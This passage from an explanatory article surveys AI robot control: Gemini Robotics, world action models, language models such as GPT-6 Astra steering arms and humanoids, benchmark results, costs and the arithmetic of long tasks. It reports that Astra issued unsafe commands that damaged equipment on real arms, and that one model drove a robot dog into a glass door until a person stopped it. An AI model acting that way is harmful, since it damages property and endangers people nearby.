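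Nothing in this procedure checks whether the chosen movement will bring the cover to the tray. The model produces movements like those that people made in similar situations, which is a fair description of pattern recognition. How well that works in new situations depends on what is new. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives progress scores, where 1 would mean finishing every task:

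| What differed from training | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
| Appearance of the scene | 0.81 |
| Instruction | 0.76 |
| Task | 0.70 |
| Movements required | 0.54 |

The robot scored almost as well when the lighting or background changed, but its score fell by about a third when it had to make new movements. RT-2 had a more severe form of the same weakness two years earlier.

### World action models

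A *world action model* predicts future camera images as well as movements. Developers usually start from a network that generates video, because they think video contains more information about motion than captioned pictures do. They then train it on robot recordings to jointly predict the next images and the movements that lead to them, so the training error has one term for the images and another for the movements.

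DreamZero, which researchers at Nvidia introduced in February 2026, is built on a video model with 14 billion weights. In their tests on real robots, it did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new surroundings. After each chunk of movement, the system replaces its predicted images with real ones from the camera, which stops prediction errors from building up. Generating video takes a lot of computation, and the researchers had to optimise the system considerably to reach seven updates a second.

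This is a weaker kind of prediction than V-JEPA 2-AC's search among candidate movements. A world action model normally predicts one future and carries out the movements that go with it. If the cover misses the tray in that prediction, the basic design has no step for rejecting the plan and trying another. Predicting images may help mainly during training, by forcing the network to represent how objects move.

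### Training on the robot's own attempts

A policy trained only on demonstrations has few examples of its own mistakes to learn from. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the camera shows a situation that a skilled operator rarely got into, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Developers therefore let the robot try the task, have people take over when it gets stuck, and train the policy on the results.

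Physical Intelligence did this with π0.6 in November 2025, using a method called Recap. A second network, the value network, estimates from the camera images how many time steps remain until the task is finished. The method then gives each stretch of movement a score, its *advantage*:

steps expected before − steps expected after − steps taken.

Suppose that, before the arm reaches for the cover, the value network predicts that the task will take 300 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 230. The advantage is 300 − 230 − 50 = 20, so the reach went better than predicted. If the cover slips and the new estimate is 290, the advantage is −40. During training, the model receives each movement with a label marking its advantage as good or bad. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the "good" label to prompt a good movement.

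The company reported that this more than doubled hourly completions on some of its hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot can therefore select a movement that worked better than its operators' movements, but it still doesn't predict what this particular cover will do.

### How the Gemini Robotics models work together

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models divide the work in the same way. In version 1.5, a planner sent the motor policy an instruction in ordinary language for each step. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to sort rubbish by local rules. The planner looks up the rules on the internet, works out which object belongs in which bin, and passes each step to the motor policy. The motor policy could also write brief reasoning before moving the robot, for example that a sweater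 would be easier to pick up if it were closer.

That version also transferred skills between robots. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes training it on data from several kinds of robot, using a mechanism called Motion Transfer. The humanoid Apollo could then do some tasks that had been demonstrated only on a two-armed research robot, and vice versa.

DeepMind released the second generation of Gemini Robotics on 30 July 2026. The motor policy, Gemini Robotics 2, can control a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller motor policy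 runs on the robot itself, for places without a reliable network.

The planner uses the motor policy as a tool, as a chatbot might use a search engine. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers register the available controls, such as a motor policy or a navigation program, and stream live video to the planner. The planner can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. DeepMind tested it with a real motor policy, a simulated one and a person steering the robot by remote control, and it beat its predecessor in all three tests. The remote-control test helps separate bad plans from bad movements, because a person can carry out almost any sensible step.

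The planner has to recognise that a step is finished before it can move on. This is called *success detection*, and ER 2 does it on continuous video so that it can catch a spill or a slip as it happens. In DeepMind's tests of two related skills, the planner placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It correctly found the moment of a key event, such as the point to stop pouring coffee, 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error hardly matters when a cover is already lying in a tray, but it matters a good deal when a cup is nearly full or a press has to stop before it cracks the part.

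The planner can also direct several robots at once. In one demonstration, the humanoid Apollo 2 and the two-armed Franka Duo share a job and hand work to each other using the planner's shared description of the scene. This suits a workshop, where a fixed arm may be better at fine assembly and a walking or wheeled robot at fetching parts.

Neither model replaces the conventional low-level controllers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, which covers an earlier motor policy, recommends using the policy with a higher-level reasoning model to judge whether an instruction is safe, and with low-level, hardware-specific controllers to prevent collisions and limit force.

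### Laboratory results for versions 2 and 2.5

Gemini Robotics 2's results vary widely by task. The figures below are from DeepMind's own tests in July 2026, as listed in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 92% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 44% |
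| Seal a ziplock bag | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | Humanoid, five-fingered hands | 32% |
| Pick up an object from a shelf | Humanoid, whole body | 76.3% |
| Pick up an object from a table | Humanoid, whole body | 68.4% |
| Pick up an object from the floor | Humanoid, whole body | 45.7% |
| Precise insertion | Two arms with grippers | 89.6% |
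| Sort varied tools into kits | Two arms with grippers | 78.9% |
| General picking and placing | Two arms with grippers | 74.2% |

The robot fails to screw in a light bulb in nearly two attempts out of three, even when the planner's instruction is correct. A planner can treat screwing in a bulb as the reverse of unscrewing it, but screwing it in is much harder for the hand. This is probably because the thread holds a bulb that is already in its socket in line, so a finger that slips only wastes a turn. To screw a bulb in, the hand has to find the start of the thread and keep the bulb straight while turning it.

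The simple grippers mostly did better than the five-fingered hands, but they were given different tasks, so the table doesn't prove that grippers are the better tool. Still, a shop would have little reason to pay for a five-fingered hand to handle the bearing cover or the tray.

Adapting to a new robot also takes some data. DeepMind tested the smaller motor policy on robots that were not in its main training. As it added hours of demonstrations for each task, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 arm and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot (Google DeepMind, 2026). With the same added demonstrations, the previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, respectively. The improvement is large, but robots that fail about a quarter of the time or more still need a person nearby.

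DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called the system the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The most detailed task figures are in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
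| Take down a hanging mug and set it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These examples are probably among the most flattering. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% across more than 200 tasks and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains are relative, so an increase of 100% could mean a rise from 40% to 80%. The July model had scored 32% with a dustpan, but the earlier model in the November comparison scored zero, so either the test or the model was different, and the two tables can't be read as one series. The report gives no new result for the light bulb.

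Version 2.5 can also adjust a movement partway through to avoid a hazard. 凤凰网 reports that this increased safe completion of tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Gemini 4 Argon, a general language model, helped develop the new version by building simulated practice scenes from pictures of real ones, identifying possible causes of a robot's failures from videos, and testing possible fixes. The strongest language models may therefore improve robots without controlling them directly.

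### Does dexterity need touch?

In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks argued that this kind of training won't produce human dexterity. He was responding mainly to companies that hoped to train humanoids on videos of people at work. Video shows where a hand goes, but not how hard it presses or what the fingertips feel when an object starts to slip. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks described an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match when their fingertips were numbed.

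Brooks also answered the objection that more data solved speech, images and text. He said engineers had spent decades working out how to record and encode those signals before learning took over, and that nobody has done the same for touch. If he is right, a larger collection of videos would still leave out the deciding fact, like the pump shop's longer log of broken drills.

The roboticist Benjie Holson tested a similar expectation that same month. He published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, choosing several because they seemed to need more than cameras and simple grippers. By December 2025, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with π0.6, including washing windows, spreading peanut butter and using a key. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had expected the key and the peanut butter to require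 force sensing, but the robots had none.

Wrist cameras appear to supply some of the missing information about force. When the gripper closes, they show its rubber fingers bending, and the object may bend too. When the robot spreads peanut butter, they show the knife flexing and the bread giving way. The network can learn from demonstrations how much bending goes with a good result, without measuring force.

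This is good evidence against the claim that such tasks need touch sensors, but weaker evidence against Brooks's wider argument. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on recordings of robots under human control, which include the exact movements of the gripper, whereas Brooks was mostly criticising videos of human hands. The robots also used simple grippers, and Gemini Robotics 2's low scores with five-fingered hands suggest that human-like hands are still a separate problem. A fairer test of Brooks's view would train the same hand with and without touch data, on tasks where the fingers block the camera's view. Holson concedes that nobody yet knows how a robot without good touch would find keys in a pocket. Fitting a seal into a groove on the far side of a pump housing is hard for the same reason.

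Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of 15. He still has doubts about reliability and safety. The same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimates that each step towards working more generally takes about ten times as much data, so days of demonstrations become weeks or months. A factory that makes one product for years could justify that much training, but a machine shop that takes on new parts every week would need a robot that learns from far fewer examples.

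## Can a general language model control a robot without a trained motor policy?

Yes, this has been possible since September 2026, although the results are still slow, imprecise and sometimes unsafe. Earlier language models almost always failed when steering a robot arm by themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra came first on a public benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of 40 policies trained on robot data. It still failed in more than three-quarters of its attempts.

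### One turn of the control loop

In Gemini Robotics and similar systems, a planner issues instructions and a motor policy produces the movements. Zhang and colleagues used no motor policy. In their set-up, the language model chooses every position the gripper moves to, and the software between the model and the motors does only fixed calculations.

Suppose the pump shop gives such a model a two-armed robot and asks it to put the bearing cover in the tray. Each turn goes as follows:

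1. The software sends the model the instruction, three camera images, the position and angle of each gripper, the joint angles and the number of steps left.
2. The model names the numbers it wants to change, for example the right gripper's height and sideways position, and writes a short note giving its reasons.
3. The software checks whether the arm can reach that target and calculates a path for the joints. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message.
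4. The arm follows the path, moving to 25 intermediate positions a second.
5. The software sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from the target, perhaps 20 millimetres.

The model can take up to 100 turns per attempt. It keeps the text of every earlier turn but only the two latest sets of images. The cameras don't measure depth, so the model has to judge distances from ordinary colour images.

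Step 3 relies on inverse kinematics, the geometry that converts a gripper position into joint angles. For a flat arm with two links of lengths *a* and *b*, the elbow must bend by an angle θ to reach a point at distance *d* from the shoulder, where

cos θ = (*d*² − *a*² − *b*²) / (2*ab*).

If both links are 40 centimetres long and the target is 40 centimetres forward and 40 up, then *d*² is 3,200. The top of the fraction is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. A real arm has more joints and needs more equations, but the calculation still involves no learning. It also doesn't account for the cover's weight or how slippery it is, and in this system it didn't guarantee a collision-free path.

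A language model can also write a program that controls the robot, or it can supervise a trained motor policy. The three methods differ in which part of the system has to react while the robot is moving.

| The language model produces | What turns this into movement | What reacts during the task |
|---|---|---|
| A target for the gripper | Inverse kinematics | The language model, every few seconds or slower |
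| A control program | The program | The program, many times a second |
| Corrections to a motor policy's proposals | The motor policy or inverse kinematics | Both, though the model reviews each proposal first |

A program written by a language model can react quickly because the model finishes writing it before the robot starts moving. But it can handle only the situations the model allowed for. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes one such system, CaP-Agent0, in which a supervising agent combines several candidate solutions into one. Using only low-level functions, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

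### Anthropic's tests in June and July 2026

In an August 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't work out how to connect to a robot dog without help. Ten months later, Opus 4.7 did every task that human teams had completed in that experiment, about 20 times faster than the fastest team (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). This was progress in connecting to a robot and programming it, but the experiment did not test whether Claude could move the dog's legs joint by joint.

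*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder skill in July by giving models from several companies control of simulated robots at different levels of detail. The tests of the robot arm used 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. The model directed each movement of the gripper and received images and force readings as feedback.

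Each model made 200 attempts, and success rates ranged from zero to 5.5%. Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 attempts. Newer models often reached the right object, and some grasped it, before failing.

Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at that point and its distance. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Full depth maps made little difference, apparently because the models couldn't extract the few numbers they needed from them.

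The models did much better with a trained motor policy called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. However, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone on the standard tasks. Mythos Preview rejected good proposals too often. It was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, and was the only model to solve a significant share of them.

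Legged robots were even harder to control. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing in real time takes about 83 corrections a second. The language models managed 0.2 to 0.4 replies a second without reasoning, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the researchers paused the simulation during each reply, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Some models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

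In tests on a real robot dog, a ready-made controller handled the walking, and the models only had to choose where to go. None of them completed even one loop of an office corridor. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the target table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the dog charging at the door until someone stopped it.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week, OpenAI robotics employee Thijs Simonian posted a video in which the model used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it took five iterations to get a good result.

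Success counts are more informative than the painting. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a test in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20. The bowl tolerates a placement error of several centimetres, which would make the puzzle piece miss its recess.

Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast on RoboDojo, a much larger benchmark. Its simulated robot has two arms with simple grippers, and its 42 tasks fall into five groups. Astra and the older GPT-5.5 each attempted every task 50 times, for a total of 2,100 attempts per model.

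| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Best trained policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: varied objects and scenes | 30.5% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 0% | 20.4% |
| Long-horizon tasks | 8.25% | 0% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 1.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.75% | 4.4% |
| Average | 22.48% | 0.88% | 19.34% |

Astra led in only two of the five groups, but by enough to have the highest average. DM0.5 was the best trained policy overall, but another trained policy, G0.5, had the highest success rates on precision and long-horizon tasks.

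The results for single tasks are more extreme. Astra completed an equation with the right block in 40% of attempts, and the trained policies never did. It also pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, against less than 1% for the best trained policy. But it never inserted test tubes in a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts, or completed the tic-tac-toe task, which another policy did in 59%. Tic-tac-toe is trivial for a model that can solve research mathematics, so Astra probably failed at moving the pieces.

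Astra's lead depends partly on the test conditions. The language models received a written description of each task and its scoring rules, such as the requirement that a named object rise at least 10 centimetres to count as picked up. Zhang and colleagues took the trained policies' scores from the public leaderboard and didn't rerun the policies with the same text. The text contained no sequence of movements, and many policies might not have been able to use it, but Astra's overall lead is only about three percentage points. The extra text can't explain the difference between Astra and GPT-5.5, because both received it.

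A second concern is that all these attempts were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also began testing on real arms but stopped after Astra repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one succeeded fully. Those attempts are a selected sample and can't give a reliable success rate, but the damage alone would rule out leaving this system unattended in a workshop.

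The researchers also had Astra write a program for two simulated five-fingered hands to play the piano. After 33 tries at a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program scored 0.90 on a measure that penalises wrong and missed notes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89 in the same set-up. The unchanged program then scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had not practised. It scored only 0.56 on a D major scale, which includes black keys, so much of its skill didn't transfer beyond the keys Astra had practised on.

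### Sharing control with a motor policy

In September 2026 the robot company Galbot published *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, which compares Astra alone, the motor policy π0.5 alone, and the two together. In the combined system, π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or corrected them.

| Test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
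| RoboDojo, 10 tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| RoboLab, 10 tasks | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, 15 tasks for a mobile robot | 33% | 23% | 39% |
| Five-fingered hands, 10 tasks (partial credit) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Each system made only five attempts per task, and the RoboDojo figure for π0.5 comes from published results. Galbot also picked mostly RoboDojo tasks that π0.5 did poorly on, which left Astra more room to improve the results.

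The same model succeeded in 26% of attempts on one benchmark and 98% on another, so a success rate means little unless you know the tasks. RoboLab's tasks mostly involve using one arm to pick up the right object and put it in the right place, while RoboDojo's include folding clothes and building a tower with two arms. The motor policy helped a great deal on RoboDojo and with the five-fingered hands, where developers had trained it on the tasks being tested. Astra did slightly better without the policy on RoboLab, where the policy had no such training.

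On RoboCasa, familiarity had a similar effect. For combinations of steps absent from the policy's training, Astra alone succeeded in 56% of attempts, π0.5 alone in 4% and the combined system in 36%. Adding Astra could also lower the policy's success rate. On a task that involved setting up a coffee mug, π0.5 alone succeeded in 60% of attempts, but the combined system failed every time.

In the combined system, Astra generated or corrected only 14% of the movement steps on RoboDojo. Much of the gain came from a few well-timed corrections, such as moving a wrist towards an object that had slipped. Berman and colleagues had found in July that a language model's supervision made a policy worse on familiar tasks. The later, better result is probably due to a better language model, but the two studies also used different policies and tasks.

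Galbot's other experiments show where Astra most needs a trained controller. In one, a simulated hand started out holding a cuboid and had to keep turning it. A policy trained for the task kept the cuboid close to the moving target angle 64% of the time, while Astra did so 4% of the time. Neither dropped the cuboid, but Astra turned it too slowly, because turning an object in the hand requires letting go with some fingers while the others support it.

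Astra also failed at walking. For each half second of motion, it had to supply 1,625 numbers describing the humanoid's posture and speed, which a trained controller then followed. In five attempts at an obstacle course, the humanoid never reached the goal. With a trained motion generator in place of Astra, it crossed the same course in 13 seconds.

### Real arms, touch and geometry in October

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra in more than 2,000 trials, some on real robots. Their set-up, GPT-GEAR, gives commands as changes from the current position, up to 20 centimetres and a quarter turn at a time, and lets the model look back at earlier images from the task.

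Astra succeeded in 83.5% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, camera angle and layout of the LIBERO tasks. Anthropic measured 5.5% in July, but Zhou and colleagues gave the model demonstrations, camera measurements and instructions to estimate depth. Their trial of four demanding tasks is a fairer comparison because Astra received only the instruction and camera images, and it succeeded 47.5% of the time. The interfaces still differ, so the exact improvement is unknown, but most of it seems to be real.

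Astra reached 26.9% on RoboDojo with these aids. Three research groups have now measured between 22% and 27% on RoboDojo using different software and different selections of tasks, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory's prompt.

The groups' results differ on whether demonstrations help. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example of each task in another layout, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% if the example used images and to 12.9% if it used text. Zhou and colleagues found that a combination of video frames, written steps and recorded movements raised success on five LIBERO-Plus tasks from 64% to 86%, while showing only the first and last frames reduced it to 46%. The form of the example evidently matters, and the task may too. An example can help an arm approach a microwave from the side instead of from above, but it may help little with inserting a tube into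 a narrow hole.

Touch data raised Astra's success rate on five tasks that involve contact from 14% with cameras alone to 30% with pictures from touch sensors, and to 50% when the software wrote out the measured forces as numbers. In one task, the model was putting a bottle on a shelf when the force rose sharply, so it backed off, adjusted its position and tried again. This supports part of Rodney Brooks's argument that vision leaves out information a robot needs. But the gain came without training on thousands of hours of touch data, which he might not have expected.

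Two other tests showed Astra's limits. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of tasks that have simple goals but require exact angles and coordinated turning, and Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts. On real robots, it succeeded in 40% of attempts overall. It was reliable at basic picking and placing, but it failed every attempt at some tasks with tighter constraints, and some of its grasps were unsafe.

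Astra also remained weak at controlling five-fingered hands. In RoboCasa tasks with a humanoid's hands, it scored 19%, while the best trained policy in the comparison scored 60.5%.

Later that month, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, reported a more favourable result on a real two-armed robot. Astra chose the right object and handled it in 90% of attempts when it controlled the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. A fixed menu like SayCan's may therefore limit a model that can work out its own movements.

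### Humanoids and robot rankings in November

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, previewed a benchmark with physical robot arms in October and added a simulated humanoid in November. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and programs it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms.

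GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra completed three tasks on every attempt: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. The conveyor task is the closest to factory work. In September the original GPT-6 Astra missed a moving object on RoboDojo's conveyor, but the two tasks are too different to show how much the newer version has improved.

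The models mostly failed at other jobs. Together they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. None put any laundry in the washing machine, perhaps because cloth changes shape whenever the hand touches it.

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, without moving a package. Artificial Analysis describes the models as "directly controlling a humanoid", which leaves unclear whether they also coordinated the legs. It seems much more likely that they were given a controller that handled the walking. In July no language model could get the same type of robot to stand up, and in September Astra couldn't walk one across a course even with a trained controller following its directions. It would be surprising if every model, including the weaker ones, could coordinate the legs perfectly two months later. If a controller did move the legs, the walking scores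 show only that the models can steer the robot.

The other main result of November is a ranking in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that combines several benchmarks. Language models hold the first two places, ahead of every system designed for robot control. Playground calculates that the leading system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold over the preceding year.

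These multiples are easy to misread because Playground's ranking uses the odds that one policy will beat another, and odds grow faster than success rates. For example, a system that wins half its contests has odds of 1, and one that wins 90% has odds of 9. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks, that share rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026, and to 43% by November.

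Precision improved too. Playground found no measurable progress on precise tasks in the year to August, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds over the next three months. Astra's September result of 4% on RoboDojo's precision tasks may therefore be out of date. Playground also found that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It offers to evaluate developers' models, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its rankings.

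### Speed and cost

A language model takes much longer to choose a movement than a motor policy does. Berman and colleagues measured typical response times of 5 to 15 seconds with images and no reasoning, and 15 to 60 seconds with a high reasoning setting. In Galbot's last walking attempt, Astra needed 250 replies, averaging almost 40 seconds each, for 30 seconds of movement. The simulation was paused for about two hours and 45 minutes while Astra produced them. The trained motion generator planned each movement in about 0.08 seconds.

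Robot arms can usually pause between movements because they don't fall over when they stop. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus, roughly nine times as long as a family of trained policies, and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long. Some attempts on real robots took about 20 minutes.

Each reply also requires the model to process a long record of the task so far. Galbot counted 1.13 billion tokens for 50 RoboDojo attempts by Astra alone, or about 23 million per attempt. Almost all of these were earlier material that the system could reuse with little computation. Letting π0.5 propose the movements cut the total by 45%. The reduction wasn't larger because Astra still had to review the proposals. Toropov put the cost of Toloka's tests at about $5 per attempt.

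Loading the 200 castings for the pump order would take 26 hours at 7.8 minutes each and add $1,000 at $5 each. Machining takes 24 minutes per housing, so the arm could still keep up with one mill if it prepared the next casting on a spare fixture. But at a success rate of 83.5%, about 33 castings would be badly seated or not loaded at all, and someone would have to notice these failures before the cutter started. These figures come from kitchen tasks and a separate cost estimate, so they indicate only the scale of the problem.

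Playground projects that, at the pace since September, the top system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12. This extends a three-month trend over a full year, and the largest jump in that trend came from the release of a few new models. Others can check the projection in late 2027, but it is too weak a basis for factory planning.

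### Robots as tools for general agents

In his essay *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola uses the title term for language models that operate robots, and sees in them "obvious potential as well as risk". The term resembles "computer use", developers' term for a model operating a screen, mouse and keyboard. It suggests treating a robot as one more device that a general agent can learn to operate, without a separate model for controlling robots.

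The 2026 results give some support to the idea that a general language model can control a robot without a trained motor policy. Astra used arms from several manufacturers without retraining and could switch between naming positions, writing programs and correcting a policy. A workshop that often takes on new parts would not have to collect demonstrations for each one. The robot would also benefit whenever a developer released a better general model. Robot-control scores rose about 25-fold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. A company that trains its own motor policy has to pay for such improvements itself.

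The main objection is that an agent can only use the abilities its tools provide. A model that replies every ten seconds can't catch a falling casting, however much it knows. Galbot's results with hands and legs suggest that some movements will continue to need a fast trained controller, even if a language model decides when to use it. The language model would then replace the planner in systems such as Gemini Robotics and take over some of the motor policy's simpler work, but the motor policy would remain.

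Dividing the work between a language model and a separate controller would also affect safety testing. Berman and colleagues point out that a model that can barely move an arm by itself may become capable as soon as someone connects it to a good controller. Testing the model alone would then underestimate what it can do in a factory.

### Evidence for and against pattern recognition

Astra used live camera images to pick up objects it had never handled, controlling robots it had not practised with. Yann LeCun's broadest claim, that language models are "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial video, therefore no longer holds. The results fit well with his milder claim that these models don't reliably predict physical consequences.

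Astra's strengths alone don't show that it plans. One would expect a model trained on huge amounts of text and pictures to recognise which block completes an equation, or which object someone means by "the tool for cutting". Trained motor policies lack much of that knowledge, but they do better at inserting tubes because their training contained many examples of similar movements. Both kinds of system could be recognising patterns from their own training data.

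Astra's response to mistakes is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took eight arrangements of objects from which the model had already picked up the right one, then interfered with its cameras or movements without explaining the change.

| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Camera images upside down | 8 |
| Camera images mirrored | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Only one wrist camera | 3 |
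| Every movement off by about 10 centimetres at random | 3 |
| Signs of all position coordinates reversed | 4 |

In one attempt with reversed coordinates, Astra tried to move towards a pair of scissors, but the wrist camera showed the edge of the table. Astra wrote in its next note that "the forward/back estimate was reversed". Its first correction targeted a position out of reach, but after several more corrections it lifted the scissors. A controller that only repeated familiar movements would have kept moving the wrong way.

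This is close to the rule-change test described earlier, but the description of the controls showed the reversed limits, which gave the model a clue. Eight attempts per condition are also too few for precise comparisons, and nobody tested a trained policy under the same changes. Ordinary feedback control could explain some of the successes, especially those with random offsets.

Astra is weaker at anticipating problems than at correcting them. In one LIBERO-Plus task, it had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer first, which sounds sensible when described in words, but the open drawer then blocked the arm's path to the bowl. On RoboDojo, it knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for the next block. Astra could easily have avoided both mistakes by predicting the state each action would lead to, which is step 3 of the planning procedure described earlier.

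By contrast, Astra succeeded in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a short list of positions and rules covered everything that mattered. On a real bench, the model would also need the shape of the arm's elbow, the space it sweeps through and the force at which a block tips over. Zhang and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of poor physical judgement from those of poor input, because the model had no depth images and could move the arm only one target at a time. The improvement with force readings suggests that input is part of the problem. Depth maps also helped, but even with perfect ones, Astra still failed about a third of the time on four demanding tasks.

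It is also uncertain how general Astra is. Outsiders can't inspect its training data, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that it included material related to their benchmark. OpenAI has robotics staff and, according to Huxiu, plans to build humanoids, so it may have trained Astra on robot movements. If so, Astra would itself be partly a trained motor policy, and its results would be weaker evidence that a general language model can control a robot without one.

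Astra's scores give some reason to doubt that explanation. Heavy training on robot recordings should have made it better at common movements such as inserting and pouring, but it did worst on those. Williams links Astra's robotics ability to an improvement in spatial reasoning, which OpenAI demonstrated by having it design a circuit board and a car transmission in 3D. Training on 3D design would help a model judge where to put a gripper but wouldn't teach it how hard to press. A robot with an unusual arrangement of joints, built after the model's training ended, would make a better test than any current benchmark.

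## Why do AI systems fail more often on longer tasks?

Every extra step in a task is another chance to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed about 30% of RoboDojo's tasks with varied objects and scenes, but only 8% of its long-horizon tasks. Success falls much more slowly with task length when the system can detect and undo its mistakes.

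### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A system with a 99% success rate per step completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, while one with a 99.9% rate completes it in 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task a system can complete with a chosen probability *s*:

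*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (*H*). At 99.9%, *H* is about 693. The system could then handle tasks ten times as long, although a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Now suppose that the system notices 90% of its failures and can retry each of those steps once. The chance of getting through one step becomes

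0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9989,

which gives 90% over 100 steps. Noticing nine failures in ten is therefore worth about as much as making failures ten times rarer.

| Conditions for each step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% reliable, no retries | 37% |
| 99.9% reliable, no retries | 90% |
| 99% reliable, 90% of failures noticed and retried once | 90% |
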